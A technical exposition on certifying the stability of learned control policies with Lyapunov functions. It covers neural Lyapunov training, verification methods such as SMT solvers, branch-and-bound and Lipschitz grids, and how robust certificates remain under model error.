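Linear control provides quadratic candidates for the Lyapunov function. The engineer approximates the dynamics near the target as linear and computes the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), the policy u = −Kx that minimises the total of a quadratic cost. Solving a matrix equation for P then gives the candidate V = xᵀPx. This V is certain to decrease only near the target, where the linear approximation is accurate.

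Higher-degree polynomials can cover more. *Sum-of-squares* methods search for a polynomial V whose rate of decrease equals a sum of squares and therefore cannot be negative. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, list the drawbacks: the optimisation problems grow quickly and are numerically sensitive, and some very simple systems are globally asymptotically stable but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

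Neural networks avoid the restriction to polynomials, but an arbitrary network need not be zero at the target or positive elsewhere. Some architectures guarantee both. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compare several, including the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz network*,

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network that stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. It follows that V lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2. These are distance bounds of the kind that set stability requires, and they hold before any training. Only the decrease of V remains to be proved.

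Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a *value function* alongside the policy to estimate the total future cost from each state. Under a stabilising policy, this cost should decrease with every step, so the value function is another candidate for V.

### Why a discounted value function can rise

Let r(x) be the cost of one step under the policy, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Most algorithms discount future costs by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the value function is

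v(x) = r(x₀) + γr(x₁) + γ²r(x₂) + …, with x₀ = x.

Everything after the first term is γv(x⁺), which means that v(x) = r(x) + γv(x⁺). Subtracting this from v(x⁺) gives

v(x⁺) − v(x) = (1 − γ)v(x⁺) − r(x).

The right side is negative only where the cost r(x) exceeds (1 − γ)v(x⁺). If γ were 1, v would fall by exactly r(x) at every step.

Suppose a policy reaches the target in two steps, with a cost of 1 for the first step and 10 for the second. With γ = 0.8, the value is 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 at the start and 10 after the first step. The value rises even though the policy reaches the target, because the cost of 10 is discounted at the start but not after the first step. With γ = 0.95, the value falls from 10.5 to 10.

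A policy can have a finite discounted value function and still fail to stabilise the system. In the running example, setting u = 0 gives x⁺ = 1.2x. With cost x² and γ = 0.5, the discounted sum is x²/(1 − 0.5 × 1.44), or about 3.57x². This is finite at every state, but the state grows without limit from any nonzero starting point.

### Adding a residual term

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, keep the value function and add a correction to it. They start from a result for linear systems by Postoyan and colleagues (2017). Written in terms of v(x), the change in the value function is

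v(x⁺) − v(x) = ((1 − γ)/γ)v(x) − r(x)/γ.

Now add a function w, the *residual term*, that satisfies w(x⁺) − w(x) ≤ r(x) − s(x) for some positive s. Since r(x)/γ is at least r(x), the costs cancel, and V = v + w changes by at most

((1 − γ)/γ)v(x) − s(x).

If s is at least a fixed fraction of v, this is negative for every γ close enough to 1. For linear systems with quadratic cost, w is quadratic, and a computer can find it by solving matrix inequalities.

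The resulting bound on γ can be stricter than necessary. For x⁺ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², the optimal policy is stabilising exactly when γ > 1/3, but the matrix inequalities prove this only for γ > 0.809. The gap arises because the inequalities must hold for all actions, not just those the policy takes. Long and colleagues present it as a limitation of classical Lyapunov analysis, but in one dimension v is a multiple of x² and falls whenever the state shrinks, so it is a classical Lyapunov function for every γ above 1/3.

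### Letting V rise for a few steps

The other change that Long and colleagues make is to require a decrease only on average over the next M steps:

(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M))/M < V(x₀),

where the weights σᵢ are nonnegative and average at least 1. At least one of the next M values of V must then be below the present one.

For the system x⁺ = 3y, y⁺ = x/30 with V = |x| + |y|, the values of V starting from (0, 1) are 1, 3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.01. V triples at every other step, so it fails the ordinary condition that it decrease at every step. With M = 2 and weights 0.4 and 1.6, the weighted average of V over the next two steps is (0.4 × 3 + 1.6 × 0.1)/2 = 0.68, which is below its starting value of 1.

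When the weights are constant and average exactly 1, an ordinary Lyapunov function is hidden in the multi-step one. For M = 2 it is

W(x) = V(x) + (σ₂/2)V(x⁺),

because its change in one step is precisely the left side of the multi-step condition minus the right. In the example W = V(x) + 0.8V(x⁺), which goes from 3.4 to 3.08 to 0.34. Long and colleagues offer a similar sum, but for these weights they require a factor below 0.2 in place of 0.8, and that sum can rise. With a factor of 0.1 it goes from 1.3 to 3.01. Their stability proof has a repairable slip too: it infers from a fall in V that the state has come closer to the target, which need not be so. Following the sublevel sets of V instead of the distance gives the same conclusion.

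On the scalar system above, two steps lower the provable bound on γ from 0.809 to 0.623, and more steps bring it closer to 1/3.

For policies already trained with reinforcement learning, Long and colleagues use neural networks for both the residual and the weights. One test system is a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it has to swing back and forth first. Any V that measures distance from the upright position must rise during the swings. With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 sampled pendulum states, and with M = 20 it held at all 1,000,000 sampled states of a cart balancing a pole. They left out a ball around the target, with radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart.

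These results are tests, despite the word "certifying" in the title. If no violation appears in 10,000 independent samples, we can be 95 per cent confident that violations occupy less than about 0.03 per cent of the sampled region. The region could still contain a small pocket of states from which the pendulum never comes upright.

The same paper does contain proofs for smaller policies, which Long and colleagues trained together with V and then checked with a formal verifier. Using three steps instead of one enlarged the certified region from 42.9 to 89.6 for a pendulum, from 21.8 to 23.9 for a vehicle following a path, and from 103.3 to 113.5 for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. But the certified set is then no longer forward invariant. A trajectory may leave it for a step or two before returning, so the verifier must also prove that the intermediate states stay inside the region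 where the model applies.

### The learner–verifier loop

A network trained on sampled states usually violates the decrease condition somewhere between those states. The standard remedy is to alternate between training and checking. Control researchers had done this with polynomial functions before Chang and colleagues introduced the neural version. In their method, a *learner* adjusts both the policy and V, and a *falsifier* searches for states that violate the conditions.

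The learner minimises a loss that Chang and colleagues call the *Lyapunov risk*. In continuous time, with N sampled states xᵢ, it is

(1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V'(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)²,

where V' is the rate at which V changes along the closed loop. Each term is zero when its condition holds and grows with the violation. The falsifier then looks for a state outside a tiny ball around the target with V ≤ 0 or V' ≥ 0. Any such state joins the training set, and the learner starts again. The loop ends when the falsifier proves that no such state exists.

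Chang and colleagues found it hard to learn a good policy from random initial parameters, so they initialised it with the LQR policy. V could still be initialised at random. They also added a loss term that penalises steep increases in V away from the target, which widens the sublevel sets and so the certified region. They applied the method to landing drones, following paths and balancing jointed planar robots.

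This loss has a flaw: the function that is zero everywhere makes it exactly zero. The falsifier would reject that function, but its counterexamples would also have zero loss and give the learner nothing to correct. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use a discrete-time loss with margins that exclude it,

max(0, ρ min(‖x‖, κ) − V(x)) and max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ),

so V has to grow with distance near the target and has to fall by at least δ. They drop the first term for architectures that are positive by construction.

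Training has three phases. The policy network first learns to imitate the LQR policy. V then trains against that fixed policy, and finally both train together. During the last two phases, a fast search looks for violations by running gradient ascent on V(x⁺) − V(x) from random states. This search can miss some violations, so an exhaustive verifier checks the result at the end of each round and adds any counterexample it finds to the next round of training.

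Nothing guarantees that the loop will end. A suitable V may not exist for the policy, the network may be too small to represent it, or the verifier may run out of time.

### Restricting the actions instead

One can also choose the certificate before learning starts. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) let the learner switch only among controllers that an engineer has designed with a Lyapunov function. In the running example with V = |x|, one could allow every action that reduces V by at least a tenth, which for positive x means the actions between −2.1x and −0.3x. The learner may choose among them by any criterion, such as saving energy, and every policy it tries is stabilising, even the poor ones early in training.

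The controllers must all lower the *same* function. One controller might produce x⁺ = 2y, y⁺ = 0, and another x⁺ = 0, y⁺ = 2x. Each alone brings every state to the origin within two steps, but alternating between them takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), then to (0, 4), and the state diverges.

This approach requires knowing a good V in advance, and that V limits what the learner can discover. If V measured distance from the upright position, the learner could never find the back-and-forth swings that a pendulum with a weak motor needs.

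### Solvers over real arithmetic

A check is *sound* if it never accepts a false certificate, though it may reject a true one. Sampling is unsound because it examines only finitely many of the infinitely many states. Every sound method has to reason about whole sets of states at once.

A *satisfiability solver* checks the decrease condition by searching for a counterexample, which is a state x in D, outside the target, with V(F(x)) ≥ V(x). If the solver proves that there is none, the condition holds.

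Solvers for nonlinear formulas often work with intervals. Suppose x⁺ = 0.5x and V = |x|, and the solver checks all states between 1 and 2. V(F(x)) is between 0.5 and 1, and V(x) is between 1 and 2, so the solver bounds V(F(x)) − V(x) between −1.5 and 0. This range includes 0, so the solver can't yet confirm that V decreases, and it splits the interval. The difference is at most 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 for states between 1 and 1.5, and at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for states between 1.5 and 2, which confirms that V decreases on both halves.

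Chang and colleagues used the solver dReal, which accepts functions such as sines and the hyperbolic tangents in their networks. It reports either that the query has no solution or that a slightly relaxed version has one. The first answer is a proof, but the second is inconclusive because the relaxed query may have a solution when the original has none, as Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) stress in *LLM2Cert*. A spurious counterexample does no harm in a training loop, since it just adds one more training state.

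Running time is the main limitation. Chang and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

### Branch-and-bound on neural-network bounds

Specialised verifiers exploit the structure of neural networks. Most networks in this field use the ReLU function, which returns max(0, z) for an input z. If the sign of z is known, the ReLU is linear. If z can be anything between −1 and 1, the ReLU's output lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. A verifier passes such linear bounds through the network layer by layer until it has an upper bound on V(F(x)) − V(x) for a whole box of states. If this upper bound is negative, the box passes. If not, the verifier *branches* by cutting the box in two or treating z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately, and then computes tighter bounds for each case.

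The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps and runs them on graphics processors. Long and colleagues used it for their proofs. Ledesma Martin and Pauli instead divide the region into boxes and use an optimiser to maximise V(F(x)) − V(x) over each box. They encode the networks exactly, with a binary variable for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and replace the nonlinear dynamics with linear upper and lower bounds.

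After checking that V decreases on a region D, one still has to choose a sublevel set that trajectories cannot leave. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compute the states reachable from D in one step and choose c below the smallest value of V on those outside D. A state in D with V ≤ c cannot reach them, because V would have to increase. For the rotating system that the engineer checked on a rectangle, this again gives the disc of radius 1.

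### A grid with Lipschitz slack

Sampling becomes sound if one knows how much the decrease can vary between samples. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Let L_V and L_F be such constants for V and for the closed loop F, and write

g(x) = V(F(x)) − V(x).

For any two states x and y, the first part of g differs by at most L_V L_F‖x − y‖ and the second by at most L_V‖x − y‖, so

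|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L_V(L_F + 1)‖x − y‖.

If y is a grid point within τ of x, then g(x) is negative whenever

g(y) < −L_V(L_F + 1)τ.

If V falls by more than this slack at a grid point, it also falls at every state within τ of that point. A finite number of evaluations is therefore enough to prove the decrease around every grid point that passes.

In the running example L_V = 1 and L_F = 0.5. With a grid spacing of 0.01, every state has a grid point within τ = 0.01, so the slack is 1 × 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.015. V falls by 0.5|x|, so the check passes at grid points where |x| is above 0.03. It fails at all other grid points, even though V falls at each of them except 0. The nearest grid point is in fact within 0.005 of any state, and using that as τ would halve both the slack and the 0.03 threshold.

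More generally, if x⁺ = ρx with 0 < ρ < 1, the check fails wherever |x| ≤ τ(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). This bound is 3τ for ρ = 0.5 and 19τ for ρ = 0.9, so slow convergence is much harder to certify.

The choice of V also affects how close to the target the check can pass. On the interval from −1 to 1, V = x² has Lipschitz constant 2, so the slack doubles to 0.03, while the fall, 0.75x², is tiny near the target. The check now passes only for |x| above 0.2. Bringing that limit back down to 0.03 would take a grid about 44 times finer.

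Checking on a grid is the simplest sound method to program, because it needs only the values of V and F at the grid points and the Lipschitz constants of both. It is also the first to become impractical as the dimension grows, since 200 points along each axis make 40,000 points in two dimensions and 6.4 × 10¹³ in six.

### The unchecked core

Interval checks fail near the target, as grid checks do. In the interval calculation above, the states between a and b pass only if 0.5b < a. Eleven intervals, each ending at 1.9 times its start, cover everything from 0.001 to 1, but an interval that starts at 0 never passes, however short it is. Any method that leaves a fixed error in its estimate of g has the same problem, because the decrease shrinks to zero at the target.

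Researchers therefore usually leave a small neighbourhood of the target, the *unchecked core*, out of the check. If V falls everywhere in a sublevel set except in the core, every trajectory from that set eventually enters the core, but it need not stay there or converge to the target. In the running example, the bound |F(x)| ≤ 0.5|x| also shows that no step leads out of the interval from −0.03 to 0.03. This interval is therefore forward invariant, and the proof gives convergence to the interval instead of to the point 0.

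Chang and colleagues argue that the core is harmless because it corresponds to physically insignificant disturbances. This would be true in many applications, such as a drone that only needs to hover within a millimetre of its goal. But staying near a point is a weaker property than asymptotic stability of that point, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli say explicitly that their check does not establish asymptotic stability.

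Cao and colleagues tested how often such concessions matter by running five earlier tools on 51 stability and safety problems. Together, the tools verified 19 by their own standards, which could allow an excluded neighbourhood or a numerical tolerance. Only 11 of those 19 passed a check of the exact conditions. A certificate that fails this stricter check may still be valid, but it is unproven.

### Closing the core with a local quadratic certificate

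Close to the target, linear control can provide the missing proof. Suppose the target is the point 0, F(0) = 0, and F is smooth there. Then F(x) = Mx + e(x), where M is a matrix and the remainder satisfies ‖e(x)‖ ≤ κ‖x‖² near 0. If the linear part is stable, it has a quadratic Lyapunov function W(x) = xᵀPx, with MᵀPM − P = −Q as before. On the full system, W changes in one step by

−xᵀQx + 2xᵀMᵀPe(x) + e(x)ᵀPe(x).

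The first term shrinks like ‖x‖² and the others at least as fast as ‖x‖³, so the first dominates near 0. If q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q, the change is negative at every nonzero x that satisfies

2‖MᵀP‖κ‖x‖ + ‖P‖κ²‖x‖² < q.

This gives a ball of known radius in which W decreases. The proof works where the grid failed because it compares the error with the decrease in W at the same state, and the error goes to zero faster than the decrease does.

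Joining the two certificates requires a sublevel set of W that lies inside this ball and contains the whole core. V guarantees that each trajectory reaches the core, and so enters the sublevel set of W. W then guarantees that the trajectory stays in that set and converges to 0. The proof still holds if V rises during this last stage.

In the running example the remainder is zero, so W = 4x²/3 certifies the core directly. In several dimensions, the largest sublevel set of W that fits inside the region where W decreases may not contain the core. Suppose the core is a disc of radius 0.03 and W decreases at states within 0.05 of the target. If the sublevel sets of W are ellipses twice as long as they are wide, the largest one that fits has a half-width of 0.025 and does not contain the core. A trajectory could then enter the part of the core outside the ellipse, where neither function certifies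 the next step. A finer grid solves this by shrinking the core to a radius below 0.025.

Learned policies can break the assumptions. A ReLU policy may have a kink at the target, so it has no linear approximation there. The designer can then switch to the LQR policy inside the sublevel set of W. More seriously, F(0) may not be 0. Long and colleagues observe that policies from reinforcement learning often settle near the target instead of at it, and then no certificate for the point 0 can exist. The designer can subtract the policy's error at the target from all its actions, or accept a small set as the target.

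### What current methods can verify

Training and verifying a policy for a system with two state variables now takes minutes. Ledesma Martin and Pauli did this for a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, with 177 parameters in the policy and a little over 300 in each neural V. The whole procedure, including enlarging the certified region afterwards, averaged between 73 and 359 seconds on a desktop processor, depending on the form of V. Of 60 runs, 59 succeeded within the time limit.

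A more flexible V did not always certify a larger area. For the pendulum, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network certified an average area of 821 after enlargement, compared with 324 for a quadratic function. For the vehicle, the quadratic function did better, with 55.8 compared with 24.2 for the network.

The planar quadrotor that Long and colleagues study has six state variables, which is typical of the larger systems with formally verified neural policies. They did not apply their method to humanoid robots or dexterous hands. They report that verification takes longer as M grows, because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state.

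Verifiers handle far larger networks in other tasks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest that included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the image problems concern small changes to individual pictures, whereas a Lyapunov certificate must hold throughout a region of states. The number of boxes needed to cover that region can grow exponentially with its dimension.

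The contest also had a set of Lyapunov problems for the planar quadrotor. The set replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that more tools can handle the problems. Each problem covers a ring of states with c₁ < V(x) < c₂, so a proof for one ring does not apply to the states nearer the target.

α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 problems in the main track, with one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. Other tools had 94 and 58 such results, and an early prototype had 955. (These counts include claimed counterexamples that a tool failed to supply.) A method can be sound on paper while the program that implements it has bugs, and most of these programs compute with rounded numbers although their proofs assume exact ones.

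Cao and colleagues avoid this dependence for some certificates. A language model proposes a formula for V and, where the system needs one, a policy. Satisfiability solvers then try to prove each condition. Conditions they cannot settle go to Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if a small trusted program has checked every step. The language model also writes the Lean proofs and revises them when Lean reports an error. Because Lean reasons about exact formulas, it can prove that V decreases at states arbitrarily close to the target, so no core remains.

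The framework verified 81 of 105 stability and safety problems. The model's first proposals, made without feedback, were enough for 63. The solvers handled polynomial systems in about 2.5 seconds on average. The other systems took about four minutes, and most of them needed Lean for at least one condition. Only 25 of the 105 problems have five or more state variables. The certificates and policies are also short formulas, which makes exact proofs feasible but leaves out the large neural networks that reinforcement learning usually produces.

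## When the certificate survives a model error

The proofs so far apply to the model. On the real system, each step ends only near the predicted state, so V can fall by less than predicted, or rise. The certificate still holds if the predicted decrease in V at each step is larger than the most the model error can add to V.

Write F̂(x) = h(x, π(x)) for the closed loop on the model and F(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the real one. Suppose the engineer knows, for each state x, a number e(x) such that

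‖F(x) − F̂(x)‖ ≤ e(x).

We take this bound to be true, leaving aside how to obtain it from data and how confident one can be in it.

### The transfer inequality

The real change in V has two parts:

V(F(x)) − V(x) = [V(F̂(x)) − V(x)] + [V(F(x)) − V(F̂(x))].

The first bracket is the change on the model, which the verifier has checked. The second compares V at two states that are at most e(x) apart, so it is at most L·e(x), where L is the Lipschitz constant of V. Hence

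V(F(x)) − V(x) ≤ V(F̂(x)) − V(x) + L·e(x).

This is the *transfer inequality*. Let m(x) = V(x) − V(F̂(x)) be the decrease margin. Wherever m(x) > L·e(x), V decreases on the real system by at least m(x) − L·e(x).

In continuous time, the rate of change of V on the true system exceeds its rate on the model by at most ‖∇V(x)‖·e(x). Zhou and colleagues use this version and require V to decrease on the model faster than β, which they choose to be larger than the model error times a bound on the gradient of V.

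The inequality assumes that the error always pushes the state in the direction in which V rises most steeply. An example in *Beyond inherent robustness* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) shows how pessimistic this can be. A storage tank follows x⁺ = x + (1 + θ)u, where θ is the unknown relative error in the strength of the pump. The tank has a *predictive controller*, which plans a few steps ahead on the model, applies the first action and then plans again. Here the controller reduces to u = −0.6x, with |u| capped at 1. With V = |x|, the margin is |u| and the model error is |θ||u|, so the transfer inequality proves convergence for |θ| < 1. The tank in fact converges for every θ between −1 and 7/3. For example, a pump three times as strong as expected (θ = 2) overshoots the target but still lands closer to it than before.

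### What has to hold on the real system

Let A be a compact target and Ω_c a compact sublevel set of V. The target is asymptotically stable for the real system, with Ω_c in its region of attraction, if F is continuous and

the bound e(x) holds at every x in Ω_c,

m(x) > L·e(x) at every x in Ω_c outside A,

F(x) is in A for every x in A.

The first condition limits the size of the certified region. If an engineer has bounded the model error only for |x| ≤ 8, the error at x = 9 could be arbitrarily large, so Ω_c has to fit inside the interval from −8 to 8. The constant L must also hold wherever a predicted or real successor can land, including points outside Ω_c, where V may be steeper.

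V is never negative, so the margin m(x) is at most V(x), which tends to zero as x approaches A. The second condition can therefore hold all the way to the target only if the model error also tends to zero there.

The third condition must be checked again, because a set that is forward invariant under the model may not be forward invariant under the real system. For x in A, the transfer inequality gives only V(F(x)) ≤ L·e(x), which allows the state to leave A. A target with some interior can remain forward invariant under a moderate error. For example, the interval from −1 to 1 is forward invariant under x⁺ = 0.5x, and it remains so under any error of magnitude up to 0.5. A single point is forward invariant only if it is an equilibrium of the real system.

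If F can jump, the difference m(x) − L·e(x) must also stay above some positive number on each band b ≤ V(x) ≤ c. An example is the earlier map that jumps at 1, which is the running example on the states x ≥ 0 with d(x) = 0 up to 1 and d(x) = 0.5 above. The error is below the margin 0.5x at every positive state, but the trajectory from 3 converges to 1.

### The running example under three error bounds

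The real closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + d(x), so the model error is |d(x)|. The Lyapunov function V = |x| has Lipschitz constant 1 and gives a margin of 0.5|x|.

Suppose that |d(x)| ≤ 0.1|x|. Then

|x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.1|x| = 0.6|x|.

The bound also implies d(0) = 0, so the origin is still an equilibrium, and it remains asymptotically stable. Convergence may be slower than in the model. A trajectory starting at 8 may need 14 steps to come within 0.01 of the origin, compared with 10 in the model.

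Now suppose that |d(x)| ≤ 0.1. V is certain to fall only where 0.5|x| > 0.1, which means |x| > 0.2. From a state with |x| ≤ 0.2, the next state satisfies |x⁺| ≤ 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so this interval is forward invariant. Outside it,

|x⁺| − 0.2 ≤ 0.5(|x| − 0.2),

and the bound on the distance to the interval halves at every step. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is therefore asymptotically stable. No smaller set follows from this bound, because a constant error d makes the state converge to 2d, and the constants between −0.1 and 0.1 produce every point of the interval.

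The bound |d(x)| ≤ 0.5|x| alone leaves no margin. The error could be d(x) = −0.5x, which takes the state to the origin in one step, or d(x) = 0.5x, which leaves every state where it is. The origin is stable in both cases, since |x⁺| ≤ |x|, but in the second it attracts no other state. A slightly weaker bound, |d(x)| ≤ 0.6|x|, permits x⁺ = 1.1x, which diverges.

### Errors that vanish at the target

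The calculation for |d(x)| ≤ 0.1|x| works in general. Suppose that V(F̂(x)) ≤ ρV(x) with ρ < 1, that V(x) ≥ a‖x‖_A, and that the error satisfies e(x) ≤ κ‖x‖_A. Then

V(F(x)) ≤ (ρ + Lκ/a)V(x).

The real system converges to A if κ < a(1 − ρ)/L. In the running example this limit is 0.5. A neural V is often much steeper in some places than its lower bound requires. With L = 50, a = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the limit drops to 0.002, so the model's error at each step would have to be less than 0.2 per cent of the distance to the target.

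An error can also vanish at the target and still prevent convergence, if it vanishes more slowly than the margin. Kuntz and Rawlings construct such a case with

x⁺ = σ(x + (1 + θ)u),

where σ takes the square root of a number's size and keeps its sign. Near the origin their controller chooses u = −x, which on the model (θ = 0) reaches the origin in one step. On the real system |x⁺| = √(|θ||x|). This is zero at the origin, but it is larger than |x| whenever 0 < |x| < |θ|. With θ = 0.01, a state at distance 0.0001 from the origin moves to distance 0.001, then to about 0.003, and on towards 0.01. The same happens on a smaller scale for every nonzero θ. To exclude such cases, Kuntz and Rawlings require that, for some error size, the ratio of the error term to the decrease stay below 1 as the state approaches the target.

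A quadratic V can meet this requirement even when a crude bound suggests that it doesn't. For V = x², the margin in the running example is 0.75x². If the engineer bounds the slope of V by one constant L over the whole region, the bound on the error's effect is 0.1L|x|, which exceeds the margin near the origin because it shrinks only linearly. A local bound on the slope avoids this problem. Both the predicted and the real successor lie within 0.6|x| of the origin, where the slope of x² is at most 1.2|x|, so the error raises V by at most 0.12x², which is less than the margin. Kuntz and Rawlings compare quadratic terms with quadratic terms to prove that a standard predictive controller with quadratic costs still converges exponentially under every small enough parameter error, provided that the dynamics are continuously differentiable and the real system can rest at the target.

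### Errors that do not vanish, and the residual set

When the error does not tend to zero at the target, the trajectories may still converge to a larger set around it. Suppose that e(x) ≤ ē throughout Ω_c. Choose a small η > 0, and let B be the set of states in Ω_c where m(x) < Lē + η. Outside B, V falls on the real system by at least η at every step. B contains the target, and any core that a verifier left unchecked belongs in it too. Let

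r = (largest value of V(F̂(x)) for x in B) + Lē.

If r < c, then Ω_r is a *residual set*. By the transfer inequality, every step from B ends in Ω_r, and every step from outside B lowers V, so no trajectory leaves Ω_r. A trajectory that starts elsewhere in Ω_c enters B within c/η steps and is in Ω_r one step later.

In discrete time, the smallest sublevel set that contains B may not be forward invariant, because a step can jump out of it. Suppose that the policy of the running example is weaker in one band, so that the model predicts 0.95x for 0.9 ≤ |x| ≤ 1 and 0.5x elsewhere, and let |d(x)| ≤ 0.1. V may fail to fall for |x| ≤ 0.2 and also in the band, where the margin is at most 0.05. The smallest sublevel set that contains all these states is |x| ≤ 1, but the state 1 can move to 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05, which is outside it. The formula gives the set |x| ≤ 1.05, which is forward invariant. In continuous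 time, the simpler choice of the smallest sublevel set works because a trajectory cannot jump.

If V falls geometrically on the model, then V(F(x)) ≤ ρV(x) + Lē, and the residual set has

r = Lē/(1 − ρ).

Above this level, the excess V(x) − r is multiplied by at most ρ in each step. With L = 1 and ē = 0.1, r is 0.2 for ρ = 0.5, 1 for ρ = 0.9 and 10 for ρ = 0.99. If the policy converges slowly, a small error in each step leads to a large residual set, because the effects of many past errors are still present when the next one occurs.

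A loose value of L also enlarges the set. Suppose V = x² on the interval from −8 to 8, with |d(x)| ≤ 0.1. Real successors lie within 4.1 of the origin, so L = 8.2, which guarantees a decrease in V only when |x| is above about 1.05. Trajectories reach that smaller interval, where V is less steep. Repeating the calculation there reduces the limit to 0.41, and a third round reduces it to 0.28. The best possible value is 0.2.

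An engineer who only needs the state to end up between −1 and 1 still does better to certify the point 0 on the model. The function max(|x| − 1, 0) is a Lyapunov function for the whole interval on the model, but its margin just outside the interval is almost zero, so an error of 0.1 appears to ruin the proof. The function is zero throughout the interval, so its value does not show how far inside a step lands. With V = |x|, the same error leaves a residual set from −0.2 to 0.2. The interval from −1 to 1 is a larger sublevel set of the same V, and it is also asymptotically stable.

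### Getting back to convergence to a point

When the target is the point 0 in the running example, the real system can rest there only if d(0) = 0. This condition does not ensure convergence. Let d(x) = x for |x| ≤ 0.1, d(x) = 0.1 for x > 0.1, and d(x) = −0.1 for x < −0.1. Then d(0) = 0 and |d(x)| ≤ 0.1, but x⁺ = 1.5x close to the origin, and a nonzero state settles at 0.2 or −0.2.

The engineer also has to know how the error grows near the origin. Suppose that |d(x)| ≤ 0.1 everywhere and |d(x)| ≤ 0.4|x| for |x| ≤ 0.25. Under the first bound, every trajectory enters the interval |x| ≤ 0.25 after finitely many steps. Inside it, the second bound gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.9|x|, so the state converges to 0. The argument works because the region where the local bound holds contains the residual set in its interior.

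Sometimes the resting point does not depend on the uncertain parameters. Kuntz and Rawlings mention path planning and inventory control as examples, and a robot that has stopped at its goal with its motors off stays there whatever its mass. Zhou and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the real system's linear approximation at the origin, and they fix the policy's bias so that the origin remains a resting point. They also require the constant margin β at every state except the origin. No continuously differentiable V can meet this requirement, because V is flat at its minimum and its rate of change tends to zero there. Their verifier excludes a small ball around the origin, and the constant margin proves convergence only to a residual set around that ball.

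When the error moves the resting point, the controller can try to estimate the error and cancel it. In the running example, the previous step reveals the error exactly, since d(x_{t−1}) = x_t − 1.2x_{t−1} − u_{t−1}. If the policy subtracts this value from its next action, the closed loop becomes

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + d(x_t) − d(x_{t−1}).

A constant error now cancels. If d varies with Lipschitz constant κ, the right side is at most (0.5 + 2κ) times the larger of |x_t| and |x_{t−1}|, so the state converges to 0 whenever κ < 0.25, even if d(0) is not zero. For predictive controllers that estimate the resting point in a similar way, Kuntz and Rawlings note that the state converges to that point only if the unknown parameters settle and the estimation errors go to zero.

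### Input-to-state stability and practical stability

A residual set describes one error size. *Input-to-state stability* covers all sizes in some range at once, by requiring

‖x_t‖_A ≤ β(‖x₀‖_A, t) + γ(ē).

Here β(s, t) is zero at s = 0, grows with s and tends to zero as t grows, while γ is continuous, increasing and zero at zero. The first term is what remains of the initial distance, and the second is the lasting effect of the error. In the running example |x_t| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x₀| + 2ē, which again gives 0.2 for ē = 0.1. The usual way to prove the property is to find a V that satisfies the distance bounds and

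V(F(x)) − V(x) ≤ −α₃(‖x‖_A) + σ(ē),

where σ, like γ, is continuous, increasing and zero at zero. The transfer inequality has this form, with σ(ē) = Lē. Kuntz and Rawlings call a system with this property *robustly* stable, and reserve *strongly* stable for one that converges to the target itself despite the error.

An older form of the condition requires V to fall only where the state is large compared with the error. Grüne and Kellett (2014), in *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems*, show that the two forms are not equivalent when the dynamics can be discontinuous. For example, let w be the error, with x⁺ = 0.5x if |w| ≤ |x| and x⁺ = 1 otherwise. V = |x| halves whenever the state is at least as large as the error, so the older condition holds. But at x = 0 any nonzero w, however small, sends the state to 1.

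*Input-to-state practical stability* adds a constant to the right side of the bound on ‖x_t‖_A that remains even when the error is zero. In *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control*, Mittal, Gallieri and colleagues (2020) prove this property for a predictive controller that uses a neural V as the cost of its final predicted state. The proof allows errors up to a limit proportional to L_f^(−N), where L_f is a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and N is the number of steps the controller looks ahead. With L_f = 1.2, looking ten steps further ahead reduces this limit to about a sixth, because early prediction errors grow along the plan. The theorem assumes a formally verified V, but during training they replaced that verification with checks on sampled states, so the theorem does not by itself cover their trained controllers.

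### A policy that works on every approximation and fails on the system

A model can be wrong even when the engineer knows the physics perfectly. A digital controller typically measures the state every T seconds and holds its action constant in between. Predicting the next state exactly means solving a differential equation, so engineers often use Euler's approximation, x⁺ = x + T·f(x, u), where f is the rate of change. For a fixed action, the one-step error shrinks like T². Even so, a policy that stabilises the approximation for every small T may fail to stabilise the real system, however small T is.

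Nešić, Teel and Kokotović (1999), in *Sufficient conditions for stabilization of sampled-data nonlinear systems via discrete-time approximations*, give a counterexample. A cart has position x₁ and velocity x₂, and the action u is its acceleration. The policy is

u = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/T.

Under Euler's model, the closed loop is x₁⁺ = x₁ + Tx₂, x₂⁺ = −x₁ − x₂. Its eigenvalues are √(1 − T) and −√(1 − T), so the model converges for every T below 1. The exact position update has an additional term, T²u/2, which changes the first equation to x₁⁺ = (1 − T/2)x₁ and the eigenvalues to 1 − T/2 and −1. For any T, a cart that starts at position 0 with velocity 1 is at position 0 again after each step, but its velocity alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

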